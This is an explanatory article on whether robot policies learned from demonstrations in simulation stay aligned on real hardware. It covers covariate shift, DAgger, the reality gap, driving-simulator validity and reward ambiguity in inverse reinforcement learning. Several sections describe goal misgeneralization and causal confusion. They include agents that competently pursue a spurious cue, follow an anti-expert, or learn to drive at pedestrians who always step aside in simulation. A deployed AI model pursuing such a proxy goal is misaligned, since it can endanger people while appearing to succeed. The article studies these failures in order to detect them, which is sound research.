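# Whether behavior learned from human demonstrations in simulation stays aligned on real robots

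## Demonstrations, simulators and what staying aligned means

Imitation learning programs a robot by example. A person performs a task while a computer records the sensor readings and the person's actions, and a learning algorithm turns the recordings into a controller that runs without the person. Engineers often do both the recording and the training in a simulator, where a crash damages nothing and thousands of copies of a robot can run at once. The controller then has to work on a physical robot, in surroundings that the simulator only approximates.

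Suppose a person drives a simulated delivery rover around a yard a few hundred times, always bringing a package to an orange flag by a wall and steering well clear of people on foot. An algorithm learns from those runs, and engineers load the result onto a real rover in a real yard, where the flag stands somewhere else. The rover may bog down in gravel that the simulator made too firm. It may also drive well but pass the flag and go to the spot by the wall where the flag stood in the simulation. The package fails to arrive in both cases, but only the second rover is misaligned in the sense used here, because it drives to the wall when the driver wanted it to go to the flag. Whether a robot stays aligned on real hardware is therefore a separate question from whether it still works.

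### The basic terms

The rover's *policy* is the function that turns its sensor readings into actions. A *demonstration* is a recorded run of the task that serves as training data. The demonstrator can be a human operator or an existing control program, and Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, count both as experts. The difference matters for alignment because a person may want much that the recordings don't show, while a program has no goals beyond those its programmer wrote down.

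*Behavior cloning* is the most direct way to use demonstrations. It treats the task as ordinary supervised learning: for each recorded observation, adjust the policy until its output is close to the action that the demonstrator took. *Inverse reinforcement learning* takes a detour. It infers a reward function, a rule for scoring behavior, under which the demonstrations come out as optimal or nearly so, and then trains a policy to score well. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a robot learning to cross a city quickly. A cloned policy might learn to turn right at a particular intersection. An inferred reward might capture the expert's preference for roads with high speed limits and few stop signs, which also applies at intersections the expert never visited. (The inference is ambiguous, since many different rewards can explain the same driving.)

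Instead of giving demonstrations, people can also watch two runs and say which was better. An algorithm then fits a reward function that reproduces their choices. A *learned reward* is a scoring function fitted to demonstrations, comparisons or labels.

A *privileged expert* is an algorithm that demonstrates a task in simulation using exact information the real robot will not have, such as the position of every rock. *Zero-shot transfer* means running a policy trained in simulation on a real robot, without further training on real data.

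### How small errors grow

A cloned policy's small mistakes change the inputs it receives next. Suppose the demonstrator always kept the rover in the middle of the path. The policy steers slightly wrong, and the rover ends up half a meter to the left. Its camera now shows a view that appears in no demonstration, so the next action is closer to a guess, and the rover may drift further. This mismatch between training data and the situations met in use is called covariate shift.

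*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the standard bound on the harm from compounding errors. Let ε be the probability that the policy picks a different action from the expert's, measured on states that the expert visits, and let T be the number of steps in a run. In the worst case, a mistake spoils every later step. The policy has T chances to make a mistake, and each mistake can spoil up to T steps, so on average the policy can lose up to T²ε more steps than the expert. A policy that errs once in a thousand steps on the expert's states could therefore lose an average of up to 10 steps in a 100-step run, compared with 0.1 if each mistake affected only its own step.

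Their remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. Train a first policy on ordinary demonstrations.
2. Let the policy drive, and record the states it reaches, bad ones included.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the data, retrain on everything, and go back to step 2.

Apart from a constant, the extra cost now grows as uTε, where ε is measured on the states the learner itself reaches and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. u is small in an open yard, but beside a cliff it can be as large as T, which makes the guarantee no better than plain cloning's.

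Ross and colleagues tried this in two video games. In the first, a human steered a kart around a track floating in space. Adding more laps of human driving did not reduce the cloned policy's falls, because the laps were nearly all alike and rarely showed how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each. In the second game, Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and compute the future exactly, which makes it an early privileged expert. The cloned player kept getting stuck against obstacles because the planner always jumped from some distance away, so its demonstrations never showed what to do when pressed against one.

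The T²ε bound assumes that the learner can reproduce the expert's choice exactly most of the time, which is reasonable for button presses but not for a steering angle. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that with continuous actions the learner's error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the physical system damps out disturbances by itself. The result covers smooth, deterministic policies trained by any algorithm that sees only expert data, so it also applies to inverse reinforcement learning without extra practice in the environment. If the system may be unstable, no method that only watches the expert can avoid exponential error growth in the worst case.

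Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, analyzed two ways around this that do not need an expert on call. In action chunking, the policy executes a short sequence of actions before using new observations. This works if the robot is already stable without the policy's feedback, as an arm can be when low-level controllers track its position commands. The second method adds random noise to the expert's actions during recording, so that the data include small deviations and the expert's corrections. On one simulated benchmark, a running "half-cheetah", enough noise did about as well as DAgger-style iterative methods.

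These are worst-case theorems, and cloned policies often work well in practice. The more relevant limit for a real rover is that each remedy covers only the environment where the data is collected. If that environment is a simulator, the robot can still reach states on real hardware that neither the expert nor the learner visited.

### ALVINN, an early transfer from synthetic roads

*ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1989) described a small neural network that steered the Navlab, a converted Chevy van at Carnegie Mellon University. The network took in a coarse camera image and laser range finder readings and chose among 45 steering directions. All 1,200 of its training examples came from a program that drew artificial roads, with no human driving. The correct answer for each image was the computed curve that would bring the van to the center of the road seven meters ahead. In present terms, the demonstrator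 was a privileged expert and the road test was a zero-shot transfer.

On new simulated images, the network came within two steering units of the correct answer about 90% of the time. On the van, it followed a 400-meter path through a wooded part of the campus at half a meter per second in sunny fall weather. Pomerleau already warned that training on a human driver would pose its own problem, because a network needs examples of recovering from mistakes as well as of accurate driving.

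In a 1991 follow-up, *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau reported that differences between the artificial and real images often led to poor driving. For example, a network trained on gently curving artificial roads handled a sharp bend poorly. Pomerleau switched to training the network to copy a human driver on the actual road, but a person who stays in the middle of the road never demonstrates how to return to it after drifting. He therefore shifted each camera image sideways in software, by up to seven quarter-meter steps in each direction, and corrected the steering label to match. About five minutes of human driving was then enough to train the network, and the van could run at its top speed of 20 miles per hour.

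### The reality gap and its parts

*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing et al., 2026) distinguishes the *reality gap*, which is the difference between the simulated and real environments, from the *performance gap*, which is the difference between one policy's results in the two. The performance gap is |J_sim − J_real|, where J is the expected total reward. A simulator can be quite wrong without producing a large performance gap if the policy tolerates the errors. Domain randomization aims to build that tolerance by varying the simulator's appearance or physics during training.

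Aljalbout and colleagues sort the causes of the reality gap by the part of the system where they arise. The causes fall into roughly five groups if they are sorted instead by what a rover's operator would notice.

| Part of the gap | Typical difference | Possible symptom on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Real sensor noise varies with lighting, motion and surface; many simulators add simple random noise of fixed size | The policy fails on readings unlike any in training |
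| Dynamics | Friction, flexing parts, worn joints and sagging battery voltage | Slipping, overshooting, too little torque |
| Timing | Motors lag, messages arrive late or not at all, control loops run at other rates | Jerky motion, freezing, instability |
| Scene | Simulated places are tidy and coarse, with generic textures | Collisions with unmodeled detail, failure to recognize objects |
| Other actors | Simulated people follow preset patterns and simple reactions | The policy takes advantage of false assumptions about how people behave |

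Unlike most of these symptoms, the one in the last row is not a failure of skill. If simulated pedestrians always step aside, a policy trained to reach the flag quickly could learn to drive straight at them, and it would do the same on a real sidewalk with no loss of control.

### Competence failures and objective failures

A *competence failure* is a run in which the robot pursues the intended outcome but fails to reach it, as with the rover in the gravel. An *objective failure* is a run in which the robot competently does something the demonstrator did not want, as with the rover parked at the wall.

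*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows both kinds of failure in the same agent, which had learned to visit colored spheres in the right order in a simulated 3D world by following an expert bot. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it skillfully around the obstacles and kept collecting penalties, even though it could observe them. It finished far below zero, whereas doing nothing or moving at random would usually have scored 0 or 1. The two kinds of failure are worth counting separately mainly because a robot that competently carries out the wrong task can do worse than an incompetent one, which mostly just fails to do its job.

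They can be hard to tell apart in a single run. Shah and colleagues offer a behavioral test that requires no claims about the network's internals. They count a policy's behavior as consistent with a goal if it performs the corresponding task well. For goal misgeneralization, they also require that the policy be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that it could do the task after a little tuning. If the rover reaches the wall from many starting points and steers around obstacles, then "drive to the wall" describes its behavior well. A rover that halts ten meters short of the flag is harder to classify. It might have stalled, or it might be responding to a dark patch on the ground as if it were the flag. Repeating the run without the patch would probably show which explanation is right.

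"What the demonstrator wanted" also needs a yardstick, and there are three candidates that can disagree.

The first is the demonstrator's actions. These are the easiest to use, because the recordings contain them and a program can measure the distance between the policy's action and the recorded one at every step. But demonstrators make mistakes, and a policy that matched the recordings perfectly would repeat them. Pomerleau replaced some of ALVINN's stored road scenes at random to clear out moments when the human driver had briefly steered the wrong way. A policy can also depart from the recorded actions in a way the demonstrator would accept, as when a rover finds a shorter safe route to the flag.

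The second yardstick is the demonstrator's intention, which here is to get the package to the flag without frightening anyone. It matters most and is the hardest to infer from data. Somebody has to write it down before the trials or ask the demonstrator about doubtful runs afterwards. When the demonstrator is an algorithm, the relevant intention is that of the engineers who wrote or chose it.

The third yardstick is a set of explicit limits, such as keeping at least 1.5 meters from any person. Engineers can check these limits against position logs without guessing what anyone intended. But the limits cover only what someone thought to specify, and the demonstrator may have occasionally broken them during training. If the real yard contains a child on a bicycle and the simulated one never did, the recorded actions don't show what the robot should do, and engineers have to judge its behavior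 by the other two yardsticks.

### Two ways to learn the wrong cue

The rover at the wall is an invented case of *goal misgeneralization*, in which the training signal is correct but the policy learns to pursue something that only coincided with the intended goal during training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In a platform game called CoinRun, they rewarded an agent only for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When they placed the coin at random, the agent ran competently to the right-hand end and generally ignored the coin. The game generates a new layout for each level, so the training levels already varied, but not in the coin's position, the one feature that would have separated the coin from the end of the level. Placing the coin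 randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

Simulated scenes are prone to coincidences of this kind, because a designer who builds a yard from a template will tend to put the flag where the template has it. Some coincidences also leave the intended goal unclear. In a maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Only the designers could say whether the intended goal was the color or the shape, because nothing in the training could establish it.

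Those agents learned from rewards, by trial and error, but Shah and colleagues' definition applies to any kind of learning. In cloned policies, the corresponding problem is often called *causal confusion*, in which the policy relies on something that accompanies the demonstrator's action but isn't the reason for it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. The light and braking coincide almost perfectly in the recordings, so a policy that can see the dashboard may learn to brake when the light is on. Since the light comes on only after braking, the car does not brake for a pedestrian. Covering the dashboard improves the policy.

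They also reproduce results from an earlier driving study in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, where one cloned policy saw the car's recent path and another did not. The policy with the extra history predicted held-out demonstrations better, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.83 against 0.99. But when the two drove, the policy with the extra history covered about half the distance, 145 against 269, and collided about twice as often, 6.5 times against 3.4. Judging policies by their agreement with recorded actions can therefore favor the worse driver.

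ALVINN had a small version of the same problem. One of the network's inputs indicated whether the road had been lighter or darker than its surroundings in the previous image, and the network had to output the same information for the current image. The two almost always agree, so the network could have copied the input to the output without using the current image. To prevent this, Pomerleau set that input to random values early in training.

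Causal confusion can also affect robot arms and learned rewards. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) deliberately induces it in a two-armed task by adding six irrelevant cubes, with fixed colors and positions, to the training scenes. The demonstrations came from a script with full access to the true state. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes a study of rewards learned from pairwise preferences in which causal confusion appeared in all three robot learning tasks, even with large numbers of preferences. Adding more data does not remove a spurious correlation if the new data contain it too.

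Goal misgeneralization always produces objective failures, more or less by definition, but causal confusion can produce either kind. A policy that relies on an irrelevant cue may drive erratically, or it may drive smoothly past a pedestrian it should have stopped for.

### Why the success rate is not enough

An invented example shows what a success rate can leave out. Suppose the engineers run the rover 100 times in simulation and 100 times on hardware, and sort each run into one of three categories. A run is a success if the package reached the flag and the rover broke no limit on the way. A second rover has the same results in simulation but different results on hardware.

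| | Successes | Competence failures | Objective failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both rovers, simulation | 92 | 6 | 2 |
| First rover, hardware | 75 | 13 | 12 |
| Second rover, hardware | 75 | 23 | 2 |

Both rovers lose 17 successes in the move, so a performance gap measured by success rate is identical for the two. The first rover's objective failures rise from 2 to 12, while the second's stay at 2 and its whole loss is in competence. The contrast sharpens if one looks only at runs in which the rover was competent at something. For the first rover, the share of those runs that went to the wrong end rises from 2 in 94, about 2%, to 12 in 87, about 14%. For the second it is 2 in 77, still under 3%. (Counts this small carry a good deal of chance variation, so with real data a tester would want more runs before leaning on the exact figures.)

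The second rover probably needs better friction and motor models, or a more robust policy, but the same work could make the first pursue the wrong goal more often. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) makes this point about robots that plan with a learned model of the world. If the reward they plan toward has a systematic bias, a better world model lets them pursue the wrong goal more effectively. Suppose engineers fixed all 13 of the first rover's competence failures, and those runs then split like its other competent ones. About 11 would become successes, raising the success rate to 86%, and about 2 would become new objective failures.

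Counting only arrivals can even reverse the ranking. Suppose that in every objective failure the rover reached the flag but brushed past someone on the way. The first rover would then have 87 deliveries and the second 77, and an operator who relied on those counts would choose the rover that brushes past people more often.

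## Collecting human demonstrations in a simulator

A rover that brushes past people on its way to the flag may have learned to do so from the person who drove it in simulation. That driver knows nobody can get hurt, and may steer closer to simulated pedestrians than to real ones. A policy that copied those runs perfectly would pass just as close to people in the real yard, even if the simulator's physics and graphics were flawless.

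Researchers who study motorists in driving simulators have long worried that people drive differently in them than on the road. They call the match between behavior in the two settings *behavioral validity* and distinguish two grades of it, which Klüver, Herrigel and colleagues (2016) describe in *The behavioral validity of dual-task driving performance*. A simulator has *absolute validity* for a measure such as following distance if people produce the same values in it as on the road. It has *relative validity* if a change in conditions moves the measure in the same direction in both settings. Klüver and colleagues use a stricter version of relative validity, in which the size of the change must match too. Krause, Yilmaz and Bengler tested a smartphone assistant for approaching traffic lights in *Comparison of Real and Simulated Driving for a Static Driving Simulator*. The assistant reduced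 speeding in both settings, but by less on the real road, so the simulator had relative validity only in the looser sense.

Relative validity is enough for most research on drivers, which tests whether one condition is worse than another. Behavior cloning also needs measurements such as passing distance to match those in real driving, because the policy copies them. If people pass simulated pedestrians half a meter closer than they pass real ones, a policy trained on their demonstrations will pass real pedestrians half a meter closer than people do.

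### How well simulated driving matches the road

The *Systematic review of driving simulator validation studies* covers 44 direct comparisons with on-road driving. The simulator reached absolute or relative validity in about half of them and neither in a third. More realistic simulators were not reliably more valid. In *Driver performance under simulated and actual driving conditions*, Groeger and Murphy summarize an earlier review of 33 studies. That review found relative validity more often, but found absolute validity in only six studies, three of them for speed.

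How closely simulator driving matches road driving depends on the measure. Klüver and colleagues had 310 people operate a car's infotainment system while driving, either in a real Mercedes or in one of five simulator setups. In the two setups with a moving platform, people kept their lane about as steadily as on the road, but they weaved more in the three fixed ones. No setup reproduced how drivers kept their distance from the car ahead. That distance varied about twice as much in the fixed simulators as on the road, and drivers followed more closely on the road, perhaps to stop other cars from merging in front of them.

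Other comparisons are similarly mixed:

- **Lane keeping.** In *Comparing treatment effects of oral THC on simulated and on-the-road driving performance*, drivers on a placebo weaved by about 20 cm in both settings. Truck drivers, however, left their lane 0.48 times a minute in a simulator against 0.19 on the road, according to *Comparing Truck Driving Performance in a Simulator and Instrumented Vehicle*.
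- **Distance keeping.** The placebo drivers in the THC study responded to a lead car's speed changes after 2.29 seconds in the simulator and 2.75 on the road, and less strongly in the simulator. But Stam (2013), in *Headway performance in the University of Twente driving simulator*, asked 22 people to take up and hold set distances and found no significant difference in the gaps they chose, although the simulated lead car looked about a third smaller than a real one.
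- **Speed.** Philips and Morton (2015), in *Making Driving Simulators More Useful for Behavioral Research*, report good matches with on-road speeds at two roundabouts and a town entrance, and describe models that convert simulator speeds into road speeds.

The effect of missing motion is clearest in braking. Drivers who intend to stop at a distant point in a real car decelerate almost constantly. *Affording Realistic Stopping Behavior* (2001) describes how drivers in simulators often brake, release and brake again instead. *Are You Used To It Yet?* (Jamson and Smith, 2003) compared 48 people's stops at a red light on a test track with a series of ten stops per driver in a fixed simulator. Only the first three or four simulated stops were significantly less smooth than those on the track. People who had used the simulator in earlier studies adapted no faster than newcomers, so a demonstrator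 probably needs warm-up runs at every session.

Asking demonstrators whether the simulator feels right is a poor substitute for measuring. In El hamdani, Bouchner and colleagues' *Fidelity Assessment of Motion Platform Cueing* (2023), drivers rated a mild motion setting as the most realistic, but they pumped the brake pedal under it and braked more naturally with stronger motion. (The real-car reference came from only two drivers.)

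Demonstrations in a simulator may also fail to capture how gently or forcefully an operator means to act. *Comparison of Driver Braking Responses in a High-Fidelity Simulator* (2002) found broadly similar patterns of last-minute braking in a simulator and on a test track. But Brown, Marshall and colleagues, in *Replicating Test Track Protocols in a Simulator*, note that the simulator drivers' braking did not properly reflect whether they had been told to brake normally or hard. If the same happens with a rover, an operator could mean to stop gently for pedestrians but produce recordings that hardly show it.

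### Risk and surprise

Evidence about how people respond to danger bears most directly on alignment, but there is less of it. In *Car drivers coping with hazardous events in real versus simulated situations*, Gemonet, Bougard and colleagues (2021) sent a one-meter gym ball across the road in front of drivers who were holding a steady speed. Before the ball appeared, speed keeping in the simulator matched the real car, so an engineer who checked only routine driving would have approved the simulator. When the ball appeared, drivers braked 20% more often in the simulator, but their steering increased markedly only in the real car. Their heart rates also rose only in the real car, by about five beats a minute.

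Drivers have more choice about how much risk to take when overtaking. Llorca and Farah (2016), in *Passing Behavior on Two-Lane Roads*, compared 781 real passing maneuvers with 487 in a simulator. Drivers spent about seven seconds in the opposing lane in both settings, but when they passed cars in the simulator, the speed difference between the two vehicles was 12.7 km/h greater. They also accepted shorter gaps in oncoming traffic and left less time to spare when an oncoming car was close. These results would fit with people taking more risks when a crash can't hurt them, although the simulator drivers also kept larger distances from the car they were passing. The real drivers were in Spain and the simulator drivers in Israel, the simulator group was eight years younger on average, and the simulated traffic never offered very long gaps. Each of these could explain part of the difference in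 behavior.

These results all come from people in cars and should apply only partly to remote operators. A person who steers a rover or flies a drone through a video link feels no acceleration from the real machine, so a simulator without motion matches the real task in that respect. The narrow view can match too, if the simulator shows exactly what the robot's camera would. The sense of danger still differs, and so does delay. With a video delay of 0.3 seconds, a rover moving at two meters per second has traveled 60 cm by the time its operator sees a frame. Operators who practice without the delay will brake too late on hardware, and those who have learned to allow for it will brake early, which a policy running on board doesn't need to do.

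### Choosing the demonstrator

Given these distortions, an engineer might prefer a privileged expert to human demonstrators. The expert never gets bored or simulator-sick, and it can label millions of states. It works well when the intention is easy to write down, such as flying through gates without touching them. But its behavior reflects a cost function or a set of rules, and people are not especially good at writing down what they want. In one drone study, a hand-written reward matched its designer's preferences in only 60.7% of comparisons.

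A hand-written model of human behavior supplies human-like data with little effort, as when a robot learns social navigation from a model of pedestrians, but the data reflect the model author's theory of how people act. If the modeled pedestrians keep a fixed distance from each other, the robot will learn that distance, and generating more data from the model won't show that people stand closer in a queue or give more room to someone on crutches.

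People can demonstrate behavior they can't put into words, but the recordings don't show which parts of a run mattered. A wide turn around a bench could be courtesy, habit or a joystick error. Finding out usually requires asking the operator or repeating the scene without the bench.

Many systems combine these sources. Zhu, Wang and colleagues, in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning for Diverse Visuomotor Skills*, recorded people with a handheld motion controller as they moved a simulated robot arm, then trained the arm's policy by trial and error on a mixed reward:

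r = λ · r_imitation + (1 − λ) · r_task

The first term came from a network that learned to distinguish the policy's behavior from the people's, and it rewarded the policy for behavior the network couldn't distinguish from theirs. Engineers wrote the second term, which rewarded completing stages such as reaching a block, lifting it and stacking it. The trained policies scored higher than the human demonstrators, but the score was the reward that the engineers had written. The comparison network received only the positions of objects, because including the arm made training worse. If a demonstrator had carefully kept the arm's elbow away from something, that care would have had little influence on the result.

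### Mixed skill, mixed strategies and the number of runs

Demonstrators differ in skill, and behavior cloning gives a clumsy run the same weight as a good one unless someone filters or labels the data. Some of the clumsiness may come from the simulator. In Klüver and colleagues' fixed simulators, older women weaved more than the other groups, but this difference was largely absent on the road and on the moving platform. Drivers with more simulator sickness kept a less steady distance. Picking the best demonstrators by simulator scores may not help much. Groeger and Murphy had 30 drivers complete two simulator drives and a road test with a professional assessor, and simulator performance was only weakly related to the errors the assessor recorded.

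When operators use different strategies, the trained policy can fail even if every demonstration is good. Suppose half the operators steer 30 degrees left around a tree and half steer 30 degrees right. A policy that outputs a single angle and minimizes squared error will learn the average, which is zero, and drive into the tree. A policy that outputs a probability for each of several actions can learn both detours without averaging them. It will also reproduce each strategy, good or bad, about as often as the operators used it.

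This is partly why there is no standard number of demonstrations to collect. Zhu and colleagues needed only a handful because their policy also learned from its own attempts. Cloning depends on whether the demonstrations cover the situations the robot will meet. If a child runs across the yard in one out of 100 demonstrations, then 200 ordinary demonstrations will contain about two such events on average, with a 13% chance (0.99²⁰⁰) of containing none. Staging the event 20 times would teach the policy more than recording another thousand deliveries without it.

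### When the demonstrator sees more than the robot

Suppose the operator watches the simulated yard from above and can see behind a hedge. In one run out of ten, a pedestrian is standing there, and the operator stops. In the other nine, the operator drives past at two meters per second. The rover's camera shows the same view of the hedge in every run. A policy trained on that camera's images with squared error will learn to pass at 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8 meters per second, whether or not anyone is there.

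More generally, if o is what the robot observes and z is what only the demonstrator knows, cloning learns a blend of the demonstrator's behavior over all the values of z that could accompany o:

π(a | o) = Σ_z p(z | o) · π_demo(a | o, z)

The weights p(z | o) come from the simulator, so they will be wrong if the real hedge hides people more often. Blending stopping and driving on also can't produce what a driver with only the rover's camera would do, which is slow to a crawl and peek around the corner. The operator never had a reason to peek, because they had the overhead view. DAgger doesn't add peeking if the expert who answers its queries still has that view, and the same problem arises with any privileged expert, since such experts are deliberately given information the robot lacks. A policy that practices on its own sensors could in principle discover peeking if its reward penalizes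 collisions heavily enough.

A difference in viewpoint can hurt imitation even when the demonstrator has no extra knowledge. In *Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences*, Karnan (2024) trained a wheeled robot to patrol a hallway from a video that a person recorded on foot, with the camera well above the height of the robot's. Karnan's method handles this mismatch, and the robot completed the patrol. In simulated driving with mismatched viewpoints, an earlier imitation method could not follow the demonstrator on all the tracks.

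### A check before training

Engineers can catch much of this before they train anything:

1. **Record what the demonstrator saw.** Store the displayed frames, with their delay, alongside the robot's sensor readings. Better still, show operators only what the robot will sense.
2. **Warm up.** Give each operator practice runs until their braking settles, which took Jamson and Smith's drivers about five stops.
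3. **Stage hazards and recoveries.** Include people who step out, blocked paths, and starts from bad positions, so that the data show how to get out of trouble.
4. **Repeat a sample on hardware.** Have the same operators drive the same scenarios with the real robot, using soft props for the hazards. Half should start on hardware, so that practice does not favor one setting.
5. **Compare the two sets.** Look at the closest approach to people, speed near them, hardest braking and choice of route, separately for routine and hazardous runs.

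Knapper, Christoph and colleagues (2015), in *Comparing a driving simulator to the real road regarding distracted driving speed*, had 16 people drive the same route twice in a simulator and twice on the road. The repeats are worth copying because they show how much the same person varies within one setting. The engineers should also decide beforehand how large a difference they would accept. Groeger and Murphy point out that failing to find a significant difference proves little, since a small sample can miss a large difference.

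Carefully matching the protocol helps. Brown and colleagues reproduced a test-track experiment on collision warnings in a very advanced simulator, down to the timing of events, and got similar results. A mismatch between simulator and real-world results may therefore be due to the scenario rather than the operators, and the scenario is the easier of the two to check first.

The project can continue despite a steady offset between how operators drive in the simulator and on hardware. If they drive 10% faster everywhere in the simulator, a correction of the kind that Philips and Morton describe may be enough. The project should stop if operators respond differently to the things the task is supposed to protect. For example, if the limit is 1.5 meters from any person, operators might pass at 1.9 meters on hardware but at 1.2 meters in the simulator. Or they might slow down for real pedestrians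 but not for simulated ones, in which case rescaling can't add the missing response to the simulated data.

A frightened operator may swerve in a way they would later call a mistake, so the hardware runs are not always the right ones to copy. Showing operators both recordings and asking which one the robot should copy would help to settle the choice. If they pick the hardware run, the engineers can collect the hazardous cases on the real robot, or change the simulator and repeat the comparison. Llorca and Farah suggest rewards and penalties to make simulator drivers more careful. But operators who are penalized for near misses respond partly to the size of the penalty, which the engineers set, and less to their own sense of how close is too close.

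## Choosing between copying actions and inferring a reward

Engineers can use demonstrations either to clone the demonstrator's actions or to infer the reward behind them. The classic argument for inferring a reward dates from work by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell in 2000. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) summarizes it this way: a reward is a more succinct and transferable description of a task than a policy. A robot with weaker motors or on a slicker floor could use the reward to work out new motions, whereas a cloned policy only imitates the demonstrated ones.

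This works only if the algorithm finds the right reward, and demonstrations from a single simulator usually fit many.

### Two routes past a wall

Suppose a pilot flies a simulated drone across a yard. Route A is 10 m long and runs beside a wall. Route B is 14 m long and stays in the open. The simulator has no gusts, so the drone never touches the wall by accident, and the pilot always takes A.

A *length-only* reward, which subtracts 1 for each meter flown, explains that choice. So does a *contact-penalty* reward, which also subtracts 100 for each contact with the wall. In the real yard, gusts push the drone into the wall on one in ten flights along A, so A's expected score under the contact-penalty reward is −10 − 0.1 × 100 = −20.

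| | Route A | Route B | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either reward, simulator | −10 | −14 | A |
| Length-only reward, real yard | −10 | −14 | A |
| Contact-penalty reward, real yard | −20 | −14 | B |

A drone that accounts for the gusts when planning switches to route B under the contact-penalty reward but stays on route A under the length-only reward. A cloned policy also stays on A, because it learned only to fly along the wall. If the pilot does mind hitting the wall, a drone that stays on A is competently following a route the pilot would have avoided in that wind.

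The drone switches to B if the penalty is above 40, since 0.1 × 40 equals the 4 m that A saves. The recordings fit penalties of 0, 39 and 1,000 equally well, and more flights in still air would not narrow the range. An algorithm that favors simple rewards would probably choose one based only on length.

### Why many rewards fit the same behavior

A second kind of ambiguity comes from *potential shaping*, which moves reward from one part of a run to another. Write R(s, a, s′) for the reward when action a takes the robot from state s to state s′. Let γ be the discount factor, a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Then choose any function φ that gives each state a number, and define

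R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γφ(s′) − φ(s)

Adding γφ(s′) − φ(s) to each step's reward gives a new reward, R′, with the same best policy. In the discounted sum over a long run, each step's γφ(s′) cancels the next step's −φ(s), leaving only −φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. Every route from the same start therefore gains or loses the same amount. If φ is higher near the rover's flag, for example, R′ rewards the rover for getting closer, but the recordings can't show whether the driver valued progress along the way or only arrival.

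Shaping of this form does no harm when the dynamics change, because the terms cancel for any sequence of states. The trouble starts when the learned reward depends only on the state and the action, as Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain. Such a reward can contain a built-in prediction of the next state:

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γφ(T(s, a)) − φ(s)

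T(s, a) is the state that the action leads to in the training simulator. If the same action leads to a different state on the real robot, the terms no longer cancel. A rover might keep earning points for turning its wheels a certain way because that turn led toward the flag in simulation, even though on wet ground it leads into a hedge. In the extreme case, the learned reward scores every action by how good it was for the expert in the simulator. Training on this reward then mostly reproduces the expert's old behavior, as cloning would have.

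Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a further ambiguity, *redistribution across successor states*. One action can have several outcomes, and the demonstrator's behavior depends only on the average reward over them. Raising the reward for one outcome and lowering it for another leaves behavior unchanged if the average stays the same. An outcome with zero probability can have any reward, which is why the penalty for being blown into the wall could take any value.

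They illustrate this with a robot on a slippery grid. When it tries to move right, it ends up in the cell to the right, the one above that or the one below that, with equal probability. A "plain" reward gives 1 point for entering any of these three cells. A "diagonal" reward gives −1 for the cell directly to the right and 2 for each of the other two. Both average 1 point for trying to move right. The cells on the left have the same rewards with the signs reversed, so both also average −1 for trying to move left and 0 for trying to move up or down. No demonstration on the slippery grid can therefore distinguish the two rewards. On a grid with good grip, however, a robot maximizing the plain reward would move right, while one maximizing the diagonal reward would move left.

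Skalse and Abate prove that if the new dynamics differ from the training dynamics at all, even in one state, then some reward that fits the demonstrator's policy perfectly gives the wrong policy under the new dynamics. Their result puts no restriction on the reward and covers the three standard models of a demonstrator, which assume either perfect choices or particular patterns of random error. They also show that two rewards that fit equally well can differ by 1, the maximum, on a scale that measures how differently rewards rank policies.

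Changing the discount factor γ causes the same problem. Suppose shaping adds 990 to the reward for the first step of a two-step detour and subtracts 1,000 from the second. With γ = 0.99 the changes cancel, but with γ = 0.95 the detour gains 990 − 950 = 40 points. Engineers can accidentally change the discounting by changing the number of steps per second, because a factor of 0.99 per step discounts a reward one second away more heavily at 50 steps per second than at 20.

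These are worst cases over every possible reward, and a real algorithm may well choose a better one. But the two-route example suggests that a natural guess, such as a reward based on length alone, can still be harmful.

Inferring a reward from human demonstrations also requires a model of how people's behavior relates to their reward. In one common model, people choose somewhat randomly but favor better actions. Skalse and Abate show that misestimating the randomness does not change the inferred ranking of policies, but any other error in the model can. A wrong assumption about the dynamics is one such error. If the pilot avoids walls out of habit from flying in real wind, they may take route B even in the windless simulator. An algorithm that models the pilot as responding to still air would then have to infer some other drawback to route A.

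### What demonstrations under several dynamics can settle

We can infer the pilot's penalty for a contact from choices between A and B only if the simulator has gusts. If gusts cause a contact on A with probability p and the penalty is c, B is better when pc exceeds 4. A pilot who takes A at p = 0.03 and B at p = 0.05 must have a penalty between 80 and 133.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a test for whether the policies of two experts who share a reward but act under different dynamics determine the whole reward. The test assumes a finite number of states and actions, and that the dynamics and both policies are fully known. It also assumes that the experts take worse actions less often but still sometimes take them, so the frequencies show how much better one action is than another.

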